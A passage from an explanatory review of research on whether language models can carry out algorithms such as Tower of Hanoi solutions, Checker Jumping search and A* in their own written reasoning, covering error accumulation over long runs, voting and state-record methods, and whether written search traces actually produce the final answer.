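Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising because working out a solution should take far more computation than following one. But these models almost certainly knew the algorithm already, since it appears in many textbooks and code libraries. If a model was already using the recursive solution without being given it, adding it to the prompt would change very little. The result does suggest that the models didn't fail for lack of a plan. It is weaker evidence about how well they follow instructions, because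 the models were only told that they "can use this algorithm as a scratchpad", and the simulator checked their moves, not how they arrived at them.

It is more puzzling that, as Shojaee and colleagues report, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 or 50 with eight disks and around move 100 with ten, while Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve. They point out that a solver applying one procedure consistently shouldn't fail earlier on a bigger puzzle. Their point is even stronger because the solutions overlap. To move twelve disks to the third peg, the recursive algorithm first moves eleven to the second, and it starts that step by moving ten to the third. The ten-disk solution is therefore the first 1,023 moves of the twelve-disk solution, and it begins with the whole eight-disk solution, so the first 255 moves are identical in all three puzzles.

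A model that ran the algorithm with a fixed chance of error at each step would, on average, get equally far into all three. Some of the difference may be noise, since there were so few responses per size. But it suggests that the stated number of disks changed how the models approached the task, whereas a program would follow the same procedure for any number of disks.

### The search in Checker Jumping

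Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test on Checker Jumping, a less well-known puzzle, to answer the objection that the Tower of Hanoi is a special case because its solution is so familiar. A row of 2n + 1 squares holds n red checkers on the left, n blue ones on the right and a gap between them, and the two colours must swap places. Checkers only move forward, either by sliding into the gap or by jumping over one checker of the other colour, and the solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Supplying an algorithm didn't help here either, and the researchers conclude that reasoning models have a general weakness in executing logical steps.

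However, the algorithm they supplied for this puzzle is of a completely different kind. It goes along the row from left to right, tries each checker's possible moves, calls itself on the resulting board and backtracks when it gets stuck. This is depth-first search over board positions, without a visited set. Working through it by hand gives the amount of searching involved:

| Checkers of each colour | Moves in the solution | Legal moves the search makes before it finds the solution |
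|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 14 |
| 3 | 15 | 36 |
| 4 | 24 | 90 |

Following this algorithm means finding a solution by search, so the argument that following the algorithm should be easier than finding a solution doesn't apply here. With four checkers of each colour, about where Shojaee and colleagues report the collapse, nearly three quarters of the moves lead to dead ends.

The pseudocode also never defines the function that tries a move, and its main loop ignores that function's return value, so if run as written, it would report that no solution exists. The counts in the table are for a version with the obvious repairs, in which the function makes the move and continues the search, and the search stops at the first solution.

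This makes Checker Jumping the part of the experiment most relevant to depth-first search. But the published comparison covers only the finished list of moves, so it can't show whether the models backtracked in the prescribed order or ignored the pseudocode and searched in their own way.

### Was the answer too long to write?

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), attributes the failures to the length of the answer. According to its acknowledgements, Anthropic's model Claude Opus wrote most of the paper. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token budget has room for the twelve-disk solution (about 41,000 tokens) but not the thirteen-disk one (about 82,000).

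This can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the whole solution takes about 2,550 tokens. An earlier version of the comment assumed that models had to rewrite the complete list at every step, which would have used up the budget at about seven disks. Lawsen withdrew that assumption after readers pointed out that it was wrong, and argued in the revised version that models choose to stop early. As evidence, the comment quotes a model that gave the pattern and then wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

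Some models clearly do this, but the comment doesn't report how often. It also doesn't explain wrong moves. A model that only stops early leaves a correct but incomplete list, whereas Shojaee and colleagues report wrong moves, typically within the first fifth of the solution. A model can also make wrong moves and stop early in the same answer. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3-4B had to solve a seven-disk puzzle, which takes 127 moves. At move 23, it moved disk 5 instead of the smallest disk. It continued with invalid moves, then wrote at step 63, the number of moves needed for six disks, that all the disks had arrived.

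Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether models fail on large Tower of Hanoi puzzles because the full answer is so long. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position and asked for only the next few moves, then started a new prompt from the resulting position. They ran ten trials for each size from three to ten disks. The model still failed consistently on puzzles with about eight or more disks. It also used fewer tokens per request on the larger puzzles, even though no request called for a long answer.

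This is good evidence that the output limit was not the main cause. It doesn't test execution alone, though, because a recursive procedure depends on both the positions of the disks and a record of which nested task is in progress, and each new prompt discarded that record. The model could recover the record by reasoning from the largest misplaced disk down to the smallest, but an uninterrupted run doesn't require this extra work.

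In a second version of the experiment, two copies of the model took turns and shared a memory. They began to struggle at four disks. In most trials they made no illegal moves but went back and forth between the same positions indefinitely. The correct procedure never returns to an earlier position, so these runs did not follow it, though a checker that looked only for illegal moves would miss the error.

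Lawsen's objection to a third puzzle, River Crossing, is stronger. Pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, no solution exists, and Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the larger sizes. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs and a boat for four. One pair can ferry each of the others in turn, which takes 197 crossings. Gemini could therefore write a correct list of moves nearly as long as the eight-disk solution when the list repeated a simple pattern.

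Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether randomness could explain the failures. Models normally pick each token partly at random, which could cause occasional slips over a long answer. With the randomness turned off, DeepSeek-R1 failed at eight disks. With it on, the model had solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and failed at nine disks.

In the remaining part of the comment, Lawsen asked for a program instead of a list of moves. The program was a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen notes that there were too few trials for firm statistics. The size of the puzzle makes no difference to this task, since the same recursive function works for three disks or 15. The models showed that they could write the algorithm, but a computer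 running the program would make the 32,767 moves.

Lawsen later said that the comment was a joke. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he described it as full of errors and found its spread "kind of scary". Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes him as saying that he had intended "obvious satire" and realised he had "messed up" when a researcher told him that real conference submissions are often about as good. The fact that it was a joke doesn't settle any of the arguments, and Kellogg notes that some of the problems it raised were real. But researchers still cite the comment as evidence. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) cites it for the finding that the same models can write a program for the puzzle, and gives the language as Python.

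### The same puzzles in 2026

Pushkin and Abbé, of EPFL and Apple, tested newer reasoning models (o4-mini, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1) on both puzzles. They supplied the optimal strategy and allowed no tools. For Checker Jumping, they listed the arrangements of checkers from which the puzzle can't be solved and told the model to make any legal move that doesn't produce one of them, so it could follow instructions instead of searching.

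The models also had to write out the board or the pegs after every move, so the researchers could tell whether a model had chosen the wrong move or recorded its result incorrectly. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini failed mainly by choosing the wrong move. In Checker Jumping, it usually chose a good move and then wrote the new board incorrectly. When the researchers gave it the move and asked only for the resulting board, taking a majority vote over 32 attempts, it did hardly better than when it also had to choose the move.

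Most of the wrong boards contained a miscount. On its hardest steps, o4-mini tended to leave one red checker out of a long row, while GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. Pushkin and Abbé suggest, but did not test, that numbering the checkers might prevent this, since every disk in the Tower of Hanoi has its own number and the models rarely recorded the disks' positions wrongly. A depth-first stack that keeps duplicates is open to the same error, because it can contain several identical entries in a row.

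These models got much further than those of 2025. When each move was made in a separate call, o4-mini completed 14% of runs with 11 checkers of each colour, which require 143 moves, but none with 12. The strategy and the format had also changed, so the improvement can't be credited to the models alone. GPT-5.2, the newest of the four, ran at low reasoning effort and is older than GPT-6.1, which Zhang and colleagues tested on text mazes.

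To address the worry that a model might recite a memorised list of moves, *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) numbered ten disks in random order instead of by size and asked for the first part of the solution. Accuracy still fell sharply as the requested part got longer, in a pattern consistent with small random errors accumulating.

### Writing A* for a computer to run

The gap between programming an algorithm and running it also appears with A*. *Navigating the Labyrinth* (Borazjanizadeh, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) introduced SearchBench, a set of 1,107 problems of 11 types, including pathfinding, puzzles and sorting. Its problems are familiar ones with the rules altered so that models could not have seen the solutions. In one, the solver has to choose coins that add up to a given sum at the lowest tax, with restrictions on which coin may follow which.

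When the models had to solve the problems in text, GPT-4 got 1.4% right and the early reasoning model o1-preview got 18.6%. The researchers also had GPT-4 write programs, which a computer then ran.

| What GPT-4 had to produce | Correct solutions |
|---|---|
| A solution in text, after four worked examples | 1.4% |
| A program of any kind | 11.7% |
| An A* program, after four examples of A* programs for other problems | about 17% |
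| An A* program written in two stages, with repeated attempts | 57.1% |

In the last method, GPT-4 first wrote a general A* function for the type of problem and then the code to set up the particular case. If the program crashed or returned the wrong kind of data, the model tried again. These checks did not cover whether the solution was correct.

GPT-4 worked out what counts as a state, which moves the rules allow and how to estimate the remaining cost. The computer then ran A*, taking states off the open list, comparing values of f and updating costs. The rise from 1.4% to 57.1% is therefore not evidence that GPT-4 could carry out the algorithm itself once someone showed it how. GPT-4's part takes a working knowledge of A*, although the prompt contained four complete A* programs to adapt. Most of the gain also came from the last method, which added the two stages and the retries, rather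 than from the A* examples alone.

The result is limited evidence even that GPT-4 knows A*. With a suitable heuristic, A* always returns an optimal solution, but only 28.6% of GPT-4's solutions were optimal, which is half of the correct ones. The other correct solutions came from programs with an error, perhaps a heuristic that overestimates the distance to the goal. The computer ran these programs as written, so the mistakes were in the algorithm rather than in its execution.

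Borazjanizadeh and colleagues found that GPT-4 did better on pathfinding problems when it could write any program than when it had to write A*. When it could choose, it mostly used depth-first search, which is simpler to program but often returned valid but suboptimal routes.

Having a computer run the search also hides inefficiency. When they worked, the programs GPT-4 wrote without A* examples took on average 900 times as long as the researchers' own A* program, and those it wrote with examples took 213 times as long. A computer can often still finish a search that slow, but a model that had to write out every expansion in text would reach its length limit long before it finished.

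Several critics of *The Illusion of Thinking* considered it artificial to forbid programs. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, describe the collapse as an "agentic gap". Lawrence Chan, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, made a similar case after reproducing some of the results for *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025). The Decoder quotes him as saying that a language model with a simple code interpreter "definitely can" do the generalised reasoning in question, and he sees little reason to judge the model without one, since chat services include it. Shojaee and colleagues reply that a maths teacher who asks for an integral by hand already has the answer and wants to know whether the student can do the working.

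Chan's position makes sense for anyone who needs a route through a maze, since a model that writes and runs ten lines of code will be faster and more reliable than one that keeps a stack in prose. Testing in-context execution, however, requires turning tools off, even if the tester checks the steps as well as the answer. A program can print its open list after every removal as easily as it can print the path, so a model with a code interpreter could submit an exact trace of A* on a 30×30 grid, with every tie broken by the stated rule, without carrying out a single expansion itself. The tester also has to confirm that the service ran no code, because the trace would look the same either way. The model may still write the program in its answer and work through it line by line, as long as nothing else runs it.

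## How errors build up over long runs

A search can take hundreds of steps, so even a model that gets 99% of steps right will probably make a mistake along the way. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of getting n steps right in a row is pⁿ. For p = 0.99 and n = 100, this is about 0.37. For an even chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a mistake, p has to be about 0.9993, or one mistake in roughly 1,400 steps.

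The same formula gives the length of run H that a model can complete with a given chance of success s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If a model independently gets each step right with probability p = 0.99, it has about a 50% chance (s = 0.5) of completing H = 69 steps without an error. At p = 0.999, H rises to 693 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that an accuracy gain that looks negligible on a short test can therefore make a model's longest run many times longer.

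How many steps A* takes on a 30×30 grid depends heavily on the tie-breaking rule. If the grid is empty and the start and goal are in opposite corners, every cell has f = 58. If ties go to the cell with the lower h, A* heads straight for the goal and expands 58 cells before removing it from the queue. If ties go to the cell added first, it expands all 899 other cells before the goal. Each expansion checks four neighbours, so the first rule requires 232 checks and the second 3,596. The table gives the chance of completing all the checks without a mistake.

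| Accuracy per check | 232 checks | 3,596 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 79% | 3% |
| 99.99% | 98% | 70% |

These figures leave out the work of finding the lowest f and copying the open list. However, they are the chances of a flawless trace, and some mistakes don't affect the answer. The formula also assumes that p stays the same throughout the run, that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects one. Experiments on long, simple procedures show that the first two assumptions are often badly wrong.

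### Mistakes that make further mistakes likelier

Sinha and colleagues designed a task to need no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a value between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user names a word, and the model adds the word's value to a running total and reports the result. They first tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of several sizes, without letting the models write any reasoning.

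All but the smallest model in each family got the first step right nearly every time. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half of the runs to include a mistake.

Part of the reason is that accuracy per turn fell as the run went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right value to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the fall was not just old mistakes being carried forward. To find the cause, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with no errors in the history, the models did somewhat worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, presumably because the text was longer. They did worse still when the history contained more errors. The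 researchers call this self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text plausibly tends to follow a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

Larger models stayed accurate for much longer. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still did worse when it contained errors.

When the Qwen3 models could reason before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer in the conversation was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Every word named so far was still in the conversation, so a model could add up the whole list again and ignore its earlier totals.

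This is only partly reassuring for search. A model could ignore its earlier frontier only by rerunning the search from the start at every step, which would take about 400,000 expansions for the 899-expansion run. The chat format also removed the reasoning from previous turns, but a model that runs A* in a single response has all its earlier steps in its context, including the wrong ones.

A correct record of earlier moves can make a model more accurate, just as a faulty one makes it less accurate. Pushkin and Abbé tested GPT-5.2 on Checker Jumping with 15 checkers of each colour. The model got the puzzle's hardest step right half the time when it started from that position, but every time when it started two moves earlier and reached the position itself.

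Sinha and colleagues also tested the parts of their task separately. Models could look up values or add pairs of numbers over long runs with almost no errors. When they were given the numbers and only had to keep a running total, accuracy slowly declined, and it declined faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Models had the most trouble keeping the state, which in this task is one number, while an A* open list may have 30 entries, each with a position and a score. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a 2026 study, tested a counter that the model writes down and reads back at every step. Inserting blocks of unrelated text harmed the accuracy of the counter far more than that of the work within each step.

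The best results came from reasoning models that received the whole list of words at once. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list on which each model gave the right total at least 80% of the time. The limit was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without written reasoning, none of the large models tested could handle more than six words.

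If the pⁿ formula held, GPT-5's result would imply one mistake in about 9,800 additions, and a model with that error rate would have a 69% chance of completing 3,596 neighbour checks without a mistake. But a sum is easier to get right than a search, because the model can add the numbers in any order, split them into groups and check each group separately. In A*, it can't decide what to expand next until it has finished the current expansion. These models are from 2025, and newer ones can probably complete longer runs.

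### Finding one rule among many

A finite-state machine has a set of states and a rule that gives the next state for every combination of state and action. One rule might be "from *cat*, on *red*, go to *desk*". Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning*, put all the rules in the prompt, gave models one action per turn and asked for the new state. They named the states and actions with unrelated everyday words so that a model couldn't guess the rules.

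Turn accuracy measures whether the model moved correctly from the state it last reported, even if that state was wrong, while task accuracy measures whether it has stayed on the correct path since the start. A model that takes one wrong turn and then follows every rule perfectly can have high turn accuracy and low task accuracy, as in the run of Dijkstra's algorithm where one missed update led to a path of length 8. In the experiments, the smaller models' turn accuracy also fell as the run continued, which is consistent with self-conditioning.

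Gemini 2.5 Flash performed very differently on two machines with 80 rules each. It ended a 50-step run with a task accuracy of about 50% on the machine with 2 states and 40 actions, and 100% on the machine with 40 states and 2 actions.

The 50% is hard to interpret because Samiei and colleagues define task accuracy in two ways. If only the reported state has to be correct, a model guessing between two states would score 50%. If every earlier turn has to be correct as well, 50% after 50 steps means about 98.6% accuracy per turn, which is far better than guessing. They seem more likely to have used the stricter definition, given how well the same model did on the other machine.

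Samiei and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the model has trouble finding the right rule among 40 that begin with the same state. In both machines, each rule shares its state or its action with 40 others, so the explanation works only if the model looks up the state first and then searches through that state's actions.

If they are right, grids suit one part of a search but not another. A grid has many cells with at most four neighbours each, like the machine with 40 states and 2 actions. Choosing the next cell from an open list is more like the other machine, because the model has to pick one entry from dozens that look nearly the same.

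A further test used a machine with 4 states and 5 actions. Models received two actions per turn and had to report only the final state. Performance collapsed, but it recovered substantially when the models could reason first, since they could then write down the state after the first action. The same kind of failure can occur at many steps of a search. A model that expands a cell and writes only the updated stack has to do the pop, the neighbour checks and the pushes without writing down any intermediate result.

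### Looking several steps back

In both of those tasks, the last answer contains everything the next step needs from the run so far, but a search also has to return to cells it found long ago. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to search, using lists of 5 to 95 arithmetic steps such as "S₇ = S₆ − S₄" and varying how far back a step's inputs could come from.

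Across 15 models, the share of correct first answers fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95 steps. When steps could use values from up to seven steps back, instead of only the most recent ones, average accuracy fell by a further 23.85 percentage points. The models included large ones such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, but no leading commercial models.

Accuracy declines more slowly than pⁿ predicts, where p is the accuracy per step and n is the number of steps. A score of 63% on 5 steps implies 91% per step, which would leave about 0.02% at 95 steps. The decline is probably slower because the average combines very different cases. Two of the models did badly at every length, and scores were 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. Accuracy drops almost immediately on hard cases and much later on easy ones, so the average falls gradually and doesn't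 show the error rate of any particular model.

Some of the difficulty also comes from the size of the numbers rather than from keeping track of steps. Repeated multiplication produced numbers above 10¹⁹⁰, and no search on a grid requires numbers that large.

Many of the failed responses contained no readable answer. As the procedure grew from 5 to 95 steps, the share of responses with a readable answer fell by about 25 points, which could account for more than half of the loss in accuracy. Models also increasingly wrote fewer steps than the procedure contained. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the share of responses with exactly the right number of steps fell by 57 points. Once a model had given a wrong answer, it almost never gave the right one later in the same response. A long A* trace could also omit steps, by going straight from a half-finished search to a path.

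A search may need information from much more than seven steps back. In the A* run straight across the 30×30 grid, a wall near the goal could force the search to return to a cell it added 50 expansions earlier. The problem is worse in depth-first search, because the model needs the oldest stack entries last, when they are furthest back in the text.

A model can avoid looking back by rewriting the whole frontier at every step, as Gemma 3 12B had to do in GraphStateEval, but this makes the run much longer. In the 899-expansion example, the successive frontiers contain about 18,000 entries in total, or around 180,000 tokens at ten tokens each.

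### Keeping the state and discarding the rest

If old mistakes and irrelevant text cause new mistakes, removing them should help. Sinha and colleagues tried this by showing Gemma 3 12B only the most recent turns, and it kept its running total correct for longer. The previous answer contained the total, so the model still had everything it needed.

Two other remedies helped less in the same study. Asking models to check their previous total before each update helped the Gemma models at first, but the extra text soon filled their context. Checking made almost no difference to the Qwen3 reasoning models, which sometimes made new errors while doing it. Majority voting over several answers produced only a small gain.

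A search would lose its frontier if the model forgot the older text. In *SKILL.state*, Badhe, Tiwari and Chung (2026) measured a similar loss in a simulated warehouse with 500 shelves. Items arrive, customers order them, and the model has to track where each item is. In their method, the model receives only the instructions, a structured record of the current state and the latest event. It reasons, writes the changes to the record and chooses an action. A program then merges the changes into the record and discards the reasoning.

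The table gives the share of correct actions by Gemini 3 Flash.

| What the model sees at each step | 100 events | 200 events |
|---|---|---|
| Everything so far | 84% | 74% |
| Everything so far, plus a state record | 91% | 88% |
| State record and latest event only | 94% | 94% |
| Most recent events only, same length as the row above | 18% | not reported |

Adding the record helped, and removing the history helped a little more. Keeping only recent text led to very poor results, because that text no longer showed where the model had put the earlier items. Over 200 events, the record also cut total token use from 2.6 million to 122,000.

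These scores are the share of actions that were correct, so 94% over 200 events means about 12 errors, and a single error can change the path of a search. The method also depends on the model updating the record correctly. The smaller Gemma 4 31B scored only 42% at 100 events, and in 68% of its errors it overwrote or dropped existing entries.

Badhe and colleagues note that the method works only if the record contains everything later steps will need. Search algorithms meet this condition unusually well, since the frontier, visited set, parents and costs so far, together with the map, determine the rest of the run. But the record keeps growing because the visited set never shrinks.

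Discarding text can also do harm. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that turns any text into a 128-bit code. One computation takes 196 calls to simple tools that do the arithmetic, but the model has to make the calls in order and carry four 32-bit numbers from each call to the next. On one of the two providers they used, 21 of the 34 runs that returned a code got it right (62%). With 99% accuracy per step, pⁿ gives a 14% chance of a correct result. Another 71 runs returned no code, including some that the researchers aborted during development, so the success rate over all 105 runs was 20%.

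The model could do this only when its own earlier reasoning stayed in the context. Without it, runs failed, usually within the first 12 to 24 steps. Moving exactly the same reasoning into the visible part of the model's messages didn't help, so the model seems to depend on its reasoning appearing in the same place as in training. A tester who deletes old reasoning to shorten a search transcript could therefore cause failures unrelated to the algorithm.

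The MD5 runs also provide clear evidence against independent errors, which would have fallen in different places. Seven long runs skipped the same eight rounds, 40 to 47 of the 64, and none of the successful runs skipped them.

### A million moves in single-step calls

The most extreme remedy is to run each step as a fresh call that includes none of the earlier text except the current state. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used this method with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each prompt contains the rule for choosing a move, the previous move and the current position, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position.

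Even at 99.9% per step, a run of this length would have essentially no chance of success. So for every step they collected answers until one was k votes ahead of all the others. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.999, a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of completing all the moves without an error, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the run's length. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and every move was correct.

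The calculation assumes that repeated attempts at a step fail independently. This was mostly true, but the model was more likely to get a step wrong twice than independence would predict. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were right only around 90% of the time. The researchers reduced these repeated errors by discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted.

One step still needed 18 votes. In the two published wrong answers, the model read the list of disks from the wrong end, so it took disk 14 to be on top of a peg when that disk was at the bottom. The same mistake with a depth-first stack would remove the oldest cell instead of the newest, turning the search into breadth-first search.

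Voting can't fix a step that the model usually gets wrong. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time, requiring a three-vote lead lowers that answer's chance of winning to 23%, and requiring a ten-vote lead lowers it to 2%. Pushkin and Abbé found steps like this in Checker Jumping. Most steps were almost free of errors, but o4-mini got a few wrong more than half the time once there were 12 checkers of each colour. Different models had trouble with different steps.

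The proposed solution has the model write eight moves ahead whenever its single-step answers disagree, and takes votes from sequences that start at the current and previous positions. The table shows the share of runs that o4-mini completed.

| Method | 11 checkers of each colour | 12 checkers of each colour |
|---|---|---|
| One call per move | 14% | 0% |
| One call per move, with voting | 76% | 16% |
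| Voting with moves written ahead | 100% | 56% |

With 12 checkers, writing ahead used about 15 times as many tokens as single calls. It worked because it restored some of the context that the single-step method removes, so isolating every step is not always best.

A* would probably be harder to split up than the Tower of Hanoi. Each Hanoi prompt contains 20 disks and a two-sentence rule throughout the run. An A* prompt would have to contain the map and the open and closed lists, which would keep changing in size. o4-mini and GPT-5.2 also miscounted checkers in long lists of similar entries, so some expansions could well be hard steps where voting makes errors more likely.

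### Who carries out a managed run

The million-move solution is a success, but each response contains at most one move. Whether this counts as the model's own execution depends on what the surrounding program does, which varies widely.

| Set-up | Chooses the next step | Works out the new state | Carries the state forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One uninterrupted response | Model | Model | Model |
| Pai and Xian, MD5 | Model | Tools do the arithmetic, model reorders the numbers | Model |
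| Meyerson and colleagues, Hanoi | Model, by vote | Model, by vote | Program |
| Badhe and colleagues, warehouse | Model | Model writes changes, program merges them | Program |
| Podstawski, depth-first search | Program picks the node, model lists its neighbours | Program | Program |

Meyerson and colleagues' program counts votes, copies the winning position into the next prompt and stops after the required number of moves. It doesn't contain the rule for moving disks, which the model seems to have applied correctly at every step.

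Succeeding with this arrangement is different from in-context execution because the program handles the things that go wrong in long runs. It chooses among conflicting answers and prevents an early mistake or a confused line of reasoning from affecting later steps. Using the same arrangement for A* would test whether a model can perform an expansion when given a correct open list, but not whether it can keep that list correct through 899 expansions.

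Even a simple format check can do some of a model's error checking for it. Meyerson and colleagues' program rejects any answer that doesn't include each of the 20 disks exactly once, so a model that loses a disk has to try again. An equivalent check for A* would reject any answer in which a cell has disappeared from the open list without moving to the closed list. The program would then catch the bookkeeping errors that a test of execution is supposed to detect.

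## Whether the written steps produce the answer

A model can write out an A* run with every line correct and still not derive its final path from those lines. Comparing answer scores with trace scores, as GraphStateEval did, can't settle whether the model used the written steps, because faulty steps can also lead to a correct answer.

Testing whether the written steps produce the answer is easier with a program that checks every step and a comparison group of models whose steps are useless. Valmeekam and colleagues used both in *Beyond Semantics*. Their models learned A* from half a million examples, so the study covers models trained to imitate a search rather than prompted to perform one.

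### Models trained on written searches

The method comes from two 2024 projects, Searchformer and Stream of Search, which trained models on searches written out as text, or traces. Lehnert and colleagues, who built Searchformer, found that even their smallest model trained on traces beat a much larger one trained on solutions alone. The advantage was greatest with 100,000 training examples or fewer. But they didn't train a model on traces unrelated to the maze, so they couldn't tell whether the content of the steps mattered.

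Valmeekam and colleagues took the architecture of a small Qwen2.5 model and cut its vocabulary to 944 tokens, which left about 380 million parameters. Starting from random weights, they trained one model on 30×30 mazes made with Wilson's algorithm, which have exactly one route between any two cells. They trained another on Searchformer-style grids, where 30–50% of the cells are randomly placed walls and loops are possible. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, its A* trace and the path. The test sets had 1,000 mazes each and covered these two types, two more types without loops, generated by Kruskal's algorithm and depth-first search, and caves dug by a random walk.

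The validator keeps its own open and closed lists. It carries out each `create` and `close` line in order and rejects the trace at the first one it can't perform. It also works out the path the trace implies and compares it with the model's plan. The table gives the percentage of each model's responses by the first error the validator found.

| First error | Wilson model | Searchformer-style model |
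|---|---|---|
| Text that isn't a proper `create` or `close` line | 35.8 | 31.1 |
| Closes a cell that isn't on the open list | 10.2 | 18.0 |
| Plan differs from the path in the trace | 8.2 | 6.7 |
| Uses a wall cell | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Never closes the goal | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Closes a cell twice | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Adds a cell that isn't a neighbour | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| No error | 42.6 | 39.7 |

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, likewise requires that each step of a valid trace obey the rules and that the steps agree with the conclusion. The validator doesn't check that each step expands the node with the lowest f, so a depth-first search written in the same format could pass. However, one bad line among thousands of tokens invalidates the whole trace.

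### Valid searches and correct plans

On new Wilson mazes, the Wilson model gave a correct plan 79.9% of the time, and 97.7% of those plans came with valid traces. A plan counted as correct if it reached the goal through free cells, even by a detour. The model did about as well on Kruskal mazes and solved 54.0% of the depth-first ones, but none of the caves or Searchformer-style grids. The Searchformer-style model solved 56.2% of the Searchformer-style grids, and 81.1% of its correct plans came with valid traces.

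Valmeekam and colleagues argue that if validity reliably predicted correct plans, every correct plan would have a valid trace. That is a strict standard for a model that makes occasional errors, and 97.7% nearly meets it. The 81.1% may also be low. For a second training run of the Searchformer-style model, the paper reports 64.9% correct plans on its own mazes and 58.9% validity. The validity figure is just below the plan accuracy on all five maze types, which suggests it is a share of all responses. If so, 91–98% of the correct plans in that run had valid traces.

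The table of errors gives better evidence that the trace and the final plan are only loosely connected. Its figures match the five test sets combined. In about 8% of responses, the Wilson model wrote a search that obeyed the validator's rules and reached the goal, but then gave a different plan. This happened in roughly one in six of the searches that did both. Correct plans after invalid traces get more attention in the paper but made up less than 2% of responses.

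The model may not have been using the trace, but reading a path off one of these traces is also hard. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A* Post-Training* points out that traces in this format don't generally determine the final answer without extra bookkeeping. On a maze, the path can be recovered because a cell's parent is the last cell closed before the line that created it. The model has to find that pair of lines for every cell on the path, working backwards through thousands of tokens, and one mistake gives a wrong plan.

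Agreement between the trace and the plan is also weak evidence that the trace produced the plan. A maze generated by Wilson's algorithm has only one route without detours, so a plan that follows that route will match any valid trace, however the model produced the plan.

Valmeekam and colleagues also trained a model on 50,000 Wilson mazes with A* traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, then tested it on shorter and longer problems.

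| Length of the A* trace in tokens | Correct plans | Valid traces among them |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000–3,500 (as in training) | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

They conclude that the model learned the style of the algorithm but not its mechanism. The last figure, 51.8%, is based on 42 valid traces out of 81 correct plans, so it could easily be off by ten percentage points. A Wilson maze on this grid has 449 free cells, and creating and closing a cell takes ten tokens, so a search of the whole maze takes 4,490 tokens. The longest problems are therefore those in which A* visits nearly every cell, and a valid trace has about 850 operations, all correct. If 51.8% of such traces are valid, about one operation in 1,300 is wrong.

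Even so, the drop is steeper than length alone would explain. Unlike a program, the model became less reliable after 3,500 tokens. If its error rate had stayed where it was on problems of familiar length, about 78% of the longest traces would have been valid.

### Traces from the wrong maze

For the comparison group, Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the traces among the training problems. Each maze kept its correct path but was paired with the A* trace from another maze, with a different start and goal. The table shows the percentage of correct plans.

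| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Caves | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, paths only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer-style, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer-style, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

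None of the traces written by the swapped models were valid. The models had learned to write a search of some other maze and then solve the one they were given. On Wilson mazes they did about as well as the models with correct traces, and on caves the Searchformer-style version did far better than its correct-trace counterpart. In a second training run of both Searchformer-style models, the swapped model scored 87.8% on caves and the correct-trace model 66.3%, a smaller but still large gap.

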